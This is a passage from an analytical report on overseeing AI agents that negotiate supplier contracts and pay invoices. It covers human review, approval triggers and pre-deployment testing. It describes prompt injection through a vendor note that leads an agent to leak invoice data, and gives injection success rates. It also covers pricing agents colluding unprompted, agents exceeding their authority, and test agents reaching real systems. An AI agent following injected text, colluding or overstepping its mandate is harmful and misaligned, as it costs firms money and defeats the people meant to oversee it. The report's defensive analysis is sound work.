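For each subject, such as liability or cancellation, the library contains the company's preferred wording, one or two alternatives the agent may accept, and examples of what it must refuse. Software compares the final document with the library word for word. Any text that doesn't match goes to a lawyer, even if the agent describes it as a minor edit. This will send many harmless changes to the lawyer, but asking a language model to judge whether a change matters would bring back the weakness the library is meant to remove.

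Changes to definitions are easy to overlook. A supplier can leave the liability clause untouched but change its effect by adding "lost profits" to the definition of "loss" ten pages earlier. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole contract, including attachments and any terms on the supplier's website that the contract refers to.

#### Separating negotiation from signature

The agent has no login for the signature service. When negotiations finish, the software freezes the text and sends it to the purchasing manager for approval, with a list of every difference from last year's contract. Any later edit cancels the approval. Reading 200 contracts a year at half an hour each takes 100 hours. At €80 an hour, that costs €8,000, which is affordable for contracts worth €30 million.

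Withholding the signature works only if the supplier knows that it matters. The agent's first message to each supplier says:

> An AI agent is negotiating for us. It cannot conclude or change a contract. We are bound only when our purchasing manager signs.

The notice also informs the supplier that it is dealing with an AI system, as EU law has required since August. It states who can sign but not how much the agent may offer, because the manufacturer wants to keep that limit confidential. The manufacturer should put the same rule into its framework agreements with regular suppliers, because UNCITRAL's text gives priority to whatever procedure the parties have agreed.

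Employees can undo these controls by acting on unsigned terms. If the warehouse accepts deliveries on such terms and accounts pays for them, a court may find that the company agreed by its conduct. The payment agent should therefore pay only against orders linked to a signed contract. A signature also doesn't cure false statements made before it. The mandate therefore limits the negotiating agent's factual claims about the company to an approved list, so it can't invent next year's order volume or a cheaper rival bid.

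#### Transcripts

The manufacturer keeps every message and draft from both sides, the checkpoint's decisions, and the versions of the model, instructions and mandate. If a supplier relies on an absurd price, the transcript may show whether the supplier noticed the error. The records can also be used against the manufacturer. Under the test in *Quoine*, an instruction to look for mistakes by the supplier's agent and accept at once would be damaging evidence. The mandate should forbid exploiting mistakes in this way, as well as any attempt at prompt injection.

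Few people will read 200 negotiation transcripts in full. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses an automated judge to score bargaining agents for honesty and credulity. The manufacturer can use a similar judge to select the transcripts that a person should read.

### A small leak and a single clause

Suppose the agent pays 2% more than it needs to on every contract, which is about what Zhu and colleagues found for weak buyers. That costs €600,000 a year, but only €3,000 per contract. Prices usually vary by more than that, so the purchasing manager could sign each contract without noticing anything odd.

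The leak shows up only in the average price over many contracts. Assume that prices normally vary around the target with a standard deviation of 5%, so about two thirds fall within 5% of it. An alert for any price more than 5% above target would then go off for about one contract in six without a leak and one in four with it, so a single alert would be weak evidence of a leak. The average of 33 contracts, roughly two months' work, has a standard deviation of only about 0.9%. If the finance director investigates whenever the two-month average is more than 1% above target, she will catch a 2% leak at the first check about seven times in eight. By then the leak will have cost €99,000, just under the €100,000 the board is prepared to lose. With no leak, about one check in eight will raise a false alarm, which averages less than one false alarm a year.

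The purchasing department has to set the targets beforehand, from market prices and raw material costs. If it uses the agent's past results instead, the 2% becomes part of the baseline and no longer shows up in the comparison.

Good average results do not protect a company from a single bad clause. Suppose the adhesive supplier offers a 3% discount, worth €4,500, if the manufacturer agrees to cover, without a cap, any claims against the supplier over products that contain its adhesive. An agent that considers only price accepts. A faulty batch then leads to claims of €2 million, which the manufacturer has to pay. A cap at the value of the contract would have limited its payment to €150,000. The 2% leak would take 40 months to cost €2 million.

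An agent that calculated the expected cost of the clause might also accept it. If one contract in 500 led to such a claim each year (an invented figure), the expected cost would be €4,000 per contract, which is less than the discount. Accepting the clause in all 200 contracts would save €900,000 a year against an expected cost of €800,000. But the chance of at least one €2 million claim in a year would be about 33%. The manufacturer can't afford that risk, so the mandate has to forbid the clause rather than let the agent weigh the risk against the discount.

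The legal rules on mistake are unlikely to help the buyer afterwards. The supplier offered a discount in return for a clause and the agent accepted the offer, which would have looked to the supplier like an ordinary bargain.

### Terms that are too good, and prices that move together

An agent can also win terms that the company can't enforce. EU late-payment law normally limits payment periods between businesses to 60 days, unless both sides expressly agree to a longer period that isn't grossly unfair to the supplier. The mandate's 60-day limit on payment therefore protects the manufacturer as well as the supplier. German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between companies, and consumers have stronger protection throughout the EU. A lawyer should review unusually favourable terms as well as unfavourable ones, particularly where the supplier is a small firm that negotiated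 without a lawyer.

Competition law is a greater danger, because a company can break it without any single contract looking wrong. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told the travel agencies using the system that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in coordination, unless they distanced themselves from it. A provider whose agents negotiate for several competing manufacturers could create a similar problem if it used one client's prices to set another's offers. Each manufacturer's contract with the provider should forbid this, and the provider should be able to show how it keeps clients' data apart.

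Agents may also set high prices without being told to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level although their instructions didn't mention collusion. If its suppliers' agents did the same, the manufacturer would pay too much. Every quarter, the purchasing manager compares rival suppliers' bids with the cost of their raw materials. If three adhesive makers raise their prices by 4% in the same week while their costs are flat, she invites a bid from a company outside the group and asks the head of legal to review the transcripts. In the meantime, the agent must not pass one supplier's bid to another, since the suppliers could then coordinate through the manufacturer.

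## Designing human oversight that catches errors

The new limits on payments and contracts still leave many decisions to people. Suppose 400 of the manufacturer's 4,000 monthly payments, about 20 each working day, now wait for a clerk because of their size, a new bank account or some other trigger. The purchasing manager also signs all 200 contracts a year. These reviews protect the firm only if the reviewers notice when something is wrong, and recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

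### Forms of oversight

The FSB draft describes several forms of human oversight. Apart from the kill switch, which the manufacturer already has, there are five.

| Form | What people do | At the manufacturer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action (human-in-the-loop) | Agree before anything happens | The purchasing manager signs each contract | Slow, and attention fades |
| Monitoring with intervention (human-on-the-loop) | Watch, and step in when needed | A clerk follows the routine payments and can halt the agent | The money may leave before anyone reacts |
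| High-level command (human-in-command) | Decide how much autonomy the agent gets | The finance director signs the mandate | Too distant to spot one bad payment |
| AI-assisted monitoring (AI-in-the-loop) | Respond to alerts from another AI system | Software flags invoices that differ from a supplier's earlier ones | The monitor may miss what the agent missed |
| Routes for appeal (contestability) | Reconsider a decision when someone objects | A supplier asks a person to look at a rejected invoice | Comes after the decision, and only if somebody complains |

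According to the draft, approval of every action is suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. That fits the contracts, since the agent negotiates fewer than one a day. For payments, the manufacturer needs a mixture, which it can adjust as conditions change. For example, two clerks could approve all 200 payments on the first day after a software update, which would take them about five hours each, and go back to the usual 20 if they find nothing wrong.

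Users of coding agents seem to make a similar shift by themselves, from approving each step to monitoring the agent. In a February 2026 study of its own customers, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grew with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. Monitoring is safer for code than for payments, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code.

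Appeals are easy to neglect when the people affected are suppliers. EU data protection law lets individuals request human review of a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. This right could cover a sole trader whose invoice the agent refuses to pay. Complaints also reveal errors that never reached a reviewer, so the accounts department should record them even when the supplier turns out to be wrong.

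### What Article 14 requires

The main binding rule in the EU is Article 14 of the AI Act. Like the Act's other duties for systems that are high-risk in the legal sense, it doesn't apply yet. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must either build in the necessary measures or tell the deployer which ones to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

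- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

If the manufacturer's contracts with freelancers made the negotiating agent high-risk, the purchasing manager would need all five abilities. For instance, she would have to know that the agent tends to accept the first price within its limit, and be able to refuse a contract without justifying the delay to the managing director.

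Article 14 is mostly about what the overseer is able to do, and it sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer has to catch. A company could therefore give a clerk good training, a clear screen and a stop button, and the clerk could still approve nearly everything. The duty to remain aware of automation bias seems particularly weak. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

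### How the FSB changed its guidance

Human oversight is the tenth of 12 sound practices in the FSB's guidance for financial firms. It is one of eight that cover an individual use of AI, from the first risk assessment to the management of outside suppliers. The other four cover the whole organisation. In the June draft, the FSB said oversight is effective only if the people involved have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

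The final October version adds risk-based approval triggers, drops the phrase "synthetic employees", and calls more intensive oversight "critical" for higher-risk uses, as CNA reports.

The change on triggers is probably the most useful. The draft had called only for approval at "appropriate checkpoints". A bank could have satisfied that with a rule that "significant" payments need approval, leaving its staff to guess whether €9,000 was significant. Much else stayed the same. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final version ties the intensity of oversight to materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, a list also in the draft. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the guidance as a toolkit that firms can tailor and that the FSB will update as needed.

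#### The dispute over "synthetic employees"

The draft had suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents as they use more of them. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, made a similar case in September. They argue that handing work to an agent doesn't reduce a company's legal duties, so the company should borrow from the way it governs staff. It should distinguish what an agent can access from what it is authorized to do, and back up written instructions with technical limits. It should also test powerful agents periodically, including by trying to manipulate them. If an agent exceeds its authority, the company would follow something like a disciplinary procedure, with responses ranging from narrower permissions to suspension and decommissioning.

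The manufacturer would have benefited from distinguishing between access and authority before the portal fraud. Most firms would ask whether a new clerk should be able to change suppliers' bank details.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, disliked the comparison between agents and employees. In its response to the draft, GFMA (2026) accepted that some controls may be similar for both, but wanted firms to focus on accountability, traceability and risk-based oversight. It also asked the FSB to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls, alerts and independent testing can work better than manual steps that add nothing, and that oversight should be judged by whether it works in practice rather than by whether a review step formally exists.

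GFMA's members would have to pay for stricter rules, which gives it a reason to prefer flexibility. But it is right about effectiveness, and the principle is more demanding than it may sound. A bank that wants to replace a reviewer with software should have to show how many errors each catches, and few firms seem to have that figure for their reviewers.

The two sides mostly want the same controls, and differ more on the assumptions behind the word "employee". A clerk who has paid invoices correctly for a year will probably do so next year, will remember being corrected, and is likely to ask a colleague about an odd instruction from a stranger. An agent's good record is much weaker evidence of how it will perform once the provider has replaced the model overnight, as happened in September. The FSB was sensible to drop the phrase, since managers who think of an agent as a colleague may well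 give it the same benefit of the doubt. Firms can still keep the lawyers' list of controls.

### How often reviewers miss errors

People who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight simulation in which participants with a computer aid missed more events than those without one when the aid failed to alert them. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

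Ben Green applied such findings to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight that most of them require. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let government agencies and vendors shift blame to the person overseeing the system. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review. Green was writing before AI agents were common, mostly about software that advises officials, such as risk scores for defendants. Newer data on agents support the first part of his argument, that people can't perform the required oversight.

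The AI company Anthropic ran the largest experiment. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, which swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

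Anthropic sells the agent and wants customers to switch to the automated check, so it has an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is very low, and their indifference alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions. Adding human review to the automated check would have achieved almost nothing, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that it let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

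An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found higher catch rates among people without a software background. Its 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and emails. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones they saw (40%).

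Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked a share of the excessive actions that was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't isolate the cause, but with at most 18 requests, fatigue can hardly have been the main problem. Participants seem to have put off the decisions when they set the rules, and then approved the requests without really deciding.

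Several other findings point to pressure and poor information:

- In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval could reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a provider shouldn't interpret it as growing trust.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't show what the command would do.

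Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In its response to the FSB, AI Standards Lab objected that the draft assumes a steady supply of people capable of oversight, and cited a 2025 study of endoscopists in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The manufacturer can cheaply guard against skill loss by having each clerk process a few dozen invoices a month without the agent, which also keeps the firm able to pay its bills if the agent is down.

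None of these experiments tested trained accounts staff on real payments. The clerks should do better than paid testers did with someone else's code, but the manufacturer has no grounds to assume they catch nearly everything.

### What the reviewer sees

Whether a reviewer catches an error depends heavily on what is on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor the file. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and nothing in the request reveals what the file contains.

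They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
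| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Whether the summary helped more than the full log is less certain, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a slight deterioration. When violations depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with the summary and 7 of 30 with the full log.

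The results probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice, because half of the requests were unsafe, while the share of payments that are wrong is closer to one in 100 than one in two. People miss more when there is less to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

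The manufacturer would gain most from adding the history of the bank details to the request. In the portal fraud, this line could have alerted a clerk: "The agent changed this account number yesterday, using an entry in the supplier portal." The request should also state whether the firm can get the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission requests should show how recoverable an action is. These facts must come from the payment system's records, because an agent that has misread an invoice will also describe it wrongly.

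### Choosing approval triggers

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate much like the SAFR checkpoint, which blocks forbidden actions, allows safe ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate blocks safe actions if its categories are too coarse, and categories that are too fine are a burden to maintain.

Yan's results are a reason to make the list of forbidden actions as long as possible. If the manufacturer never wants the agent to pay an account outside the approved list, asking a clerk about each such payment only creates opportunities to approve one. A clerk should get the cases where the answer depends on the circumstances and the clerk can find information the software lacks, for example by phoning the warehouse.

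The manufacturer's existing triggers react to large amounts, new accounts and the daily total. They miss small invoices for goods that never arrived. So the finance director adds three more: a missing delivery note, a price more than 5% above the order, and an invoice that closely resembles an earlier one. Each has a written reason, which makes it easier to remove a trigger that turns out to catch nothing.

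Too many triggers make human review expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. Language model fees made up most of the rest. Pan works for MongoDB, whose databases companies use to build agents, and McKinsey advises companies on automation, so both companies benefit if firms see human review as a cost to reduce. The estimate also covers only one type of agent. But review would be expensive for the manufacturer too. At three minutes a payment and €40 an hour, reviewing all 4,000 payments would take 200 hours and cost €8,000 a month, whereas reviewing 400 would cost €800.

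### Measuring whether the reviewers catch anything

The FSB draft advises firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, and to investigate reviewers who always approve or who override an agent so often that something must be wrong with the agent. But the approval rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer's effectiveness. Suppose 10 of the 400 payments in the clerk's queue are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 390 payments, or 97.5%, while one who catches six of the ten errors would approve 98.5% and one who never reads anything would approve 100%. The first two rates are too close to reliably tell those reviewers apart.

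Planted errors provide a much better measure. Airports have long used them, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. At the manufacturer, an internal auditor adds ten false payment requests, such as a duplicate with a different invoice number, to the queue each month. The payment service discards any that the clerk approves, using a list that neither the clerk nor the agent can see.

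After one month, ten planted errors are too few to judge a clerk by. If the clerk catches six, the true catch rate could be from about 26% to 88%. If the clerk catches 36 of 60 over six months, the range narrows to roughly 47% to 72%. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, since a clerk who spots every crude duplicate may still miss a careful forgery.

| Measure | What to look for | How it can mislead |
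|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | A fall over several months, or one type that always gets through | The planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Override rate | No refusals for weeks, or a sudden rise | A good agent gives the reviewer little to refuse |
| Time per decision | Many approvals within a few seconds | A slow reviewer may just be distracted |
| Workload | More misses late in the day or after a long run of requests | Averages hide the end of the month |

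In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds even when the screen showed the least information. If half of the clerk's approvals take less than five seconds, the clerk can't be checking the delivery note. The firm should use its own data to set the workload limit, but the decline in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to be careful with long runs. One clerk can handle the manufacturer's 20 requests a day, but needs a second clerk to take some of the 80 or so extra invoices that arrive on each of the last four days of the month.

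The clerks should know that some errors are planted and that the results won't reduce their bonus. Otherwise they may refuse anything slightly unusual, which would delay payments to suppliers. The finance director therefore also counts the correct payments that clerks refuse. In Germany and some other countries, the works council has a say in such measurements because they are a form of employee monitoring.

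### Better triggers or better reviewers

Oversight stops only the wrong payments that the triggers send to a reviewer and the reviewer then catches. Suppose that 20 payments a month are wrong in ways the runtime checkpoint doesn't detect. If the triggers send half of them to the clerk, who catches 60% of those, the clerk stops six. The other 14 go through, four because the clerk approved them and ten because the clerk never saw them.

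Even a perfect reviewer could stop only ten. The table compares the possible improvements. The comparison assumes that two reviewers working separately miss different things and that better triggers double the queue to 800 payments.

| Option | Wrong payments reviewed | Catch rate | Stopped | Passed | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | 10 | 60% | 6 | 14 | €800 |
| Second reviewer for the same payments | 10 | 84% | 8.4 | 11.6 | €1,600 |
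| Better triggers | 16 | 60% | 9.6 | 10.4 | €1,600 |
| Better triggers and a second reviewer | 16 | 84% | 13.4 | 6.6 | €3,200 |
| Review of all 4,000 payments | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 | €8,000 |

For the same extra €800, better triggers stop 3.6 more wrong payments a month than the current arrangement, and a second reviewer stops 2.4 more. At €2,500 per wrong payment, both options are worth the money unless the firm would have recovered most of the losses anyway. The longer queue may tire the clerk, but better triggers still stop more wrong payments than the current arrangement as long as the clerk catches more than 37.5% of those in the queue.

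The last row depends on a guess that the catch rate would halve if clerks reviewed ten times as many payments. If it stayed at 60%, they would stop 12. But a drop that large is plausible, because the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment fell by about two thirds over a long session.

In general, the firm gains most by improving whichever of the two shares is lower. The manufacturer can estimate the reviewer's share by planting errors in the queue. To estimate the triggers' share, the auditor has to plant false invoices in the agent's inbox and count how many reach a clerk. Checking a random sample of the 3,600 payments that no clerk sees would take much longer, because only ten of them are wrong. A monthly sample of 100 would contain a wrong payment about once every four months.

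The calculation treats each error as independent, but agents' errors often aren't. If the reviewer's misses were independent, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have missed all three payments in the portal fraud only about 6% of the time. But the payments all looked correct for the same reason, so a clerk who approved the first would almost certainly have approved the others, and so would a second clerk looking at the same screen. Phoning the supplier is a better check than either clerk because it is the only one that doesn't rely on the record the agent had overwritten.

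## Testing an agent before it goes live

The figure of 14 wrong payments a month getting past the manufacturer's triggers and clerks was an assumption, and only a test can show whether the real number is closer to 4 or 40. The agent's mandate ends on 31 December, and the software company wants to replace the agent with a version that runs on a different language model. The finance director decides to test the new version as if it were the firm's first agent, and staff will pay the invoices by hand until it passes.

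| Stage | What happens | Volume | What the firm could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The finance director decides what counts as a failure and how many the firm can accept | None | Nothing |
| Isolated test | The whole system works through prepared cases | 3,000 invoices, 200 mock negotiations, 500 attacks | Nothing, if the isolation holds |
| Shadow mode | The agent proposes payments for live invoices, but staff make the payments | 4,000 invoices in a month | Nothing, if the agent can't send anything |
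| Capped pilot | The agent pays a few suppliers | 400 payments in eight weeks | Up to €25,000 a day |

### What counts as a failure

The definitions of failure come before the tests because a project team that has seen the results may be tempted to reclassify a duplicate payment as a data problem.

| Failure | Example | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong cost code | 1% (40 a month) |
| Delay | The agent holds back a correct payment | 2% (80 a month) |
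| Costly | The firm pays an invoice twice or pays the wrong amount | 0.1% (4 a month, or €10,000) |
| Critical | Money goes to an unapproved account, or the kill switch doesn't work | None in any test |

Without the row on delays, an agent that paid nothing would get a perfect score. The 0.1% rate is a business decision. If the firm recovered none of the four payments, it would lose €120,000 a year, more than the €96,000 cost of having clerks review every invoice. The rate is acceptable only because honest suppliers usually return money they weren't owed.

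Testers record both what the agent proposes and which proposals pass the checkpoint. If the checkpoint rejects 50 wrong proposals, the firm loses nothing, but it learns how heavily it depends on the checkpoint.

### Who has to be independent

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance for US banks on checking models before relying on them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed.

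This guidance still lets developers test their own models. Independence matters for the people who question the model and its tests, but the agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about which part of the organisation the reviewers work in. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank that can't wait for validation should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Vendor products need validation too, even if the code is secret.

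However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

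On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework that does cover agents. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for it. The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents among the uses that may get closer attention. Examiners may look for evidence such as independent challenge and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose vendors keep changing them.

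The manufacturer can borrow the idea of effective challenge from banking. The software company and the IT department build most of the tests, and an outside tester decides whether the agent has passed. The tester also prepares 500 of the 3,000 invoices, so that the software company can't tune the agent to them. Like the internal auditor, the tester can go directly to the board. The auditor checks whether the tests were rigorous rather than repeating them, which is the role the Federal Reserve generally gives internal audit.

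### Testing the whole system in isolation

A language model's security score is weak evidence of how secure an agent using that model will be. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

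The manufacturer therefore tests the new version with the instructions, tools, mandate, checkpoint and approval screen it will have in real use. IMDA also advises firms to test the entire workflow, in an environment as close to the real one as possible. Testers who looked only at the final payment would miss an agent that reached the right amount without opening the delivery note.

Realistic testing can be dangerous, though, and IMDA warns against giving agents access to real tools too early. In several cases in 2026, a misconfiguration let agents under test reach real outside systems. The Hugging Face breach in July also began in a test environment. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators are now asking banks what stops their agents from exceeding their authority and how the banks would shut the agents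 down.

The manufacturer could make a similar mistake. Suppose an IT employee makes the test realistic by copying the live system's settings, including the bank's address and a working login. The agent would then try to pay 3,000 old invoices, worth €7.5 million, a second time. It would be even less likely to stop if the testers had told it that everything around it was simulated.

The test environment should have no route to the internet, logins that work nowhere else, a dummy bank, and a mail server that keeps every message. Before the first run, someone who didn't build the environment tries to reach the real bank, the real mail server and an ordinary website from inside it. All three attempts must fail. The tester repeats this check after every change to the settings, and an alarm on outgoing traffic stops the test if anything gets out.

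### What to measure

IMDA lists four things to test in an agent: task execution, policy compliance, tool calling and robustness. An agent that handles money needs three more tests, listed in the last three rows of the table.

| Measure | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Task execution | Each invoice ends in the right payment or the right refusal |
| Policy compliance | A €14,000 payment goes to a clerk in one piece |
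| Tool calling | The agent looks up the order before it proposes a payment, and uses the right order number |
| Robustness | The accounting system stops responding halfway through, and the agent doesn't pay twice |
| Consistency | The same invoice gets the same result five times |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Hidden text in an invoice changes nothing |
| Behaviour with other agents | A supplier's agent can't talk the firm's agent out of its mandate |

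When Singapore's digital ministry launched the framework, it said IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

An agent that solves a task once may fail at it the next time, so consistency needs its own measure. Researchers use pass^k, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. In practice, attempts are often related, so testers have to measure pass^k directly rather than calculate it from the agent's single-attempt success rate.

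*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows how wide the gap can be between succeeding once and succeeding every time on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of the tasks, but all three times on only 31%. On the other 23% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single test run would have counted some of those tasks as solved.

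*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader study of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks and 26 airline customer-service cases involving refunds and cancellations, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

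Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though the models became much more accurate. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service cases much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model, which is discouraging for anyone planning to use an agent for payments. Models released since then may do better, and two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for judging any one firm's agent.

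Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the figure is useful only alongside accuracy. But a firm can work around a consistent failure, for example by using software to send invoices in Polish to a clerk if the agent always misreads them. The tester therefore runs 200 difficult invoices five times each and counts an invoice as failed if any of the five runs goes wrong.

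The models' stated confidence became more accurate on average, but they didn't reliably get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so the manufacturer shouldn't let the agent decide which payments need a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the airline set's 50 cases because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. The manufacturer's old payment records will contain mistakes too, so two employees separately work out the right result for each test invoice before the agent sees it.

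### What 3,000 clean trials prove

If the agent processes 3,000 test invoices without a costly error, the tester can work out how high the true error rate might still be.

If the agent fails on a share p of invoices, it gets any one of them right with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, it gets n of them right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

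(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is roughly 3/n.

If an agent processes 3,000 test invoices without an error, its true error rate is probably below 0.1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. An agent that makes 4,000 payments a month could still average up to 4 bad ones a month within that limit.

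| Clean trials | Error rate probably below | Bad payments a month | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 40 | €100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 | €10,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 | €2,500 |

An agent that handles 300 invoices flawlessly in a demonstration could still lose €100,000 a month, the most the board is prepared to lose. Each trial also has to use a different invoice. Running the same 300 invoices ten times each shows whether the agent is consistent, but it doesn't count as 3,000 cases.

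A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which after 3,000 trials is roughly 6 bad payments a month. If the software company then fixes the fault, the trial count restarts at zero because the earlier trials tested a different version.

A firm that insists on zero failures can also reject a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 0.02%, five times better than the firm requires, would still make at least one error in 3,000 trials about 45% of the time. If the firm instead runs 10,000 trials and allows up to four errors, it gets slightly more assurance, and the same agent passes about 95% of the time. However, it is difficult to prepare 10,000 invoices with answers that two people have checked.

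#### Rare cases

The calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones the agent will handle in real use. Suppose 1% of invoices arrive just after a supplier has changed its bank details, and the agent mishandles one in 20 of them. A random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 such invoices, and the agent has roughly a one-in-five chance of getting them all right. Once live, it would make two of these errors a month, and each could cost much more than a duplicate payment.

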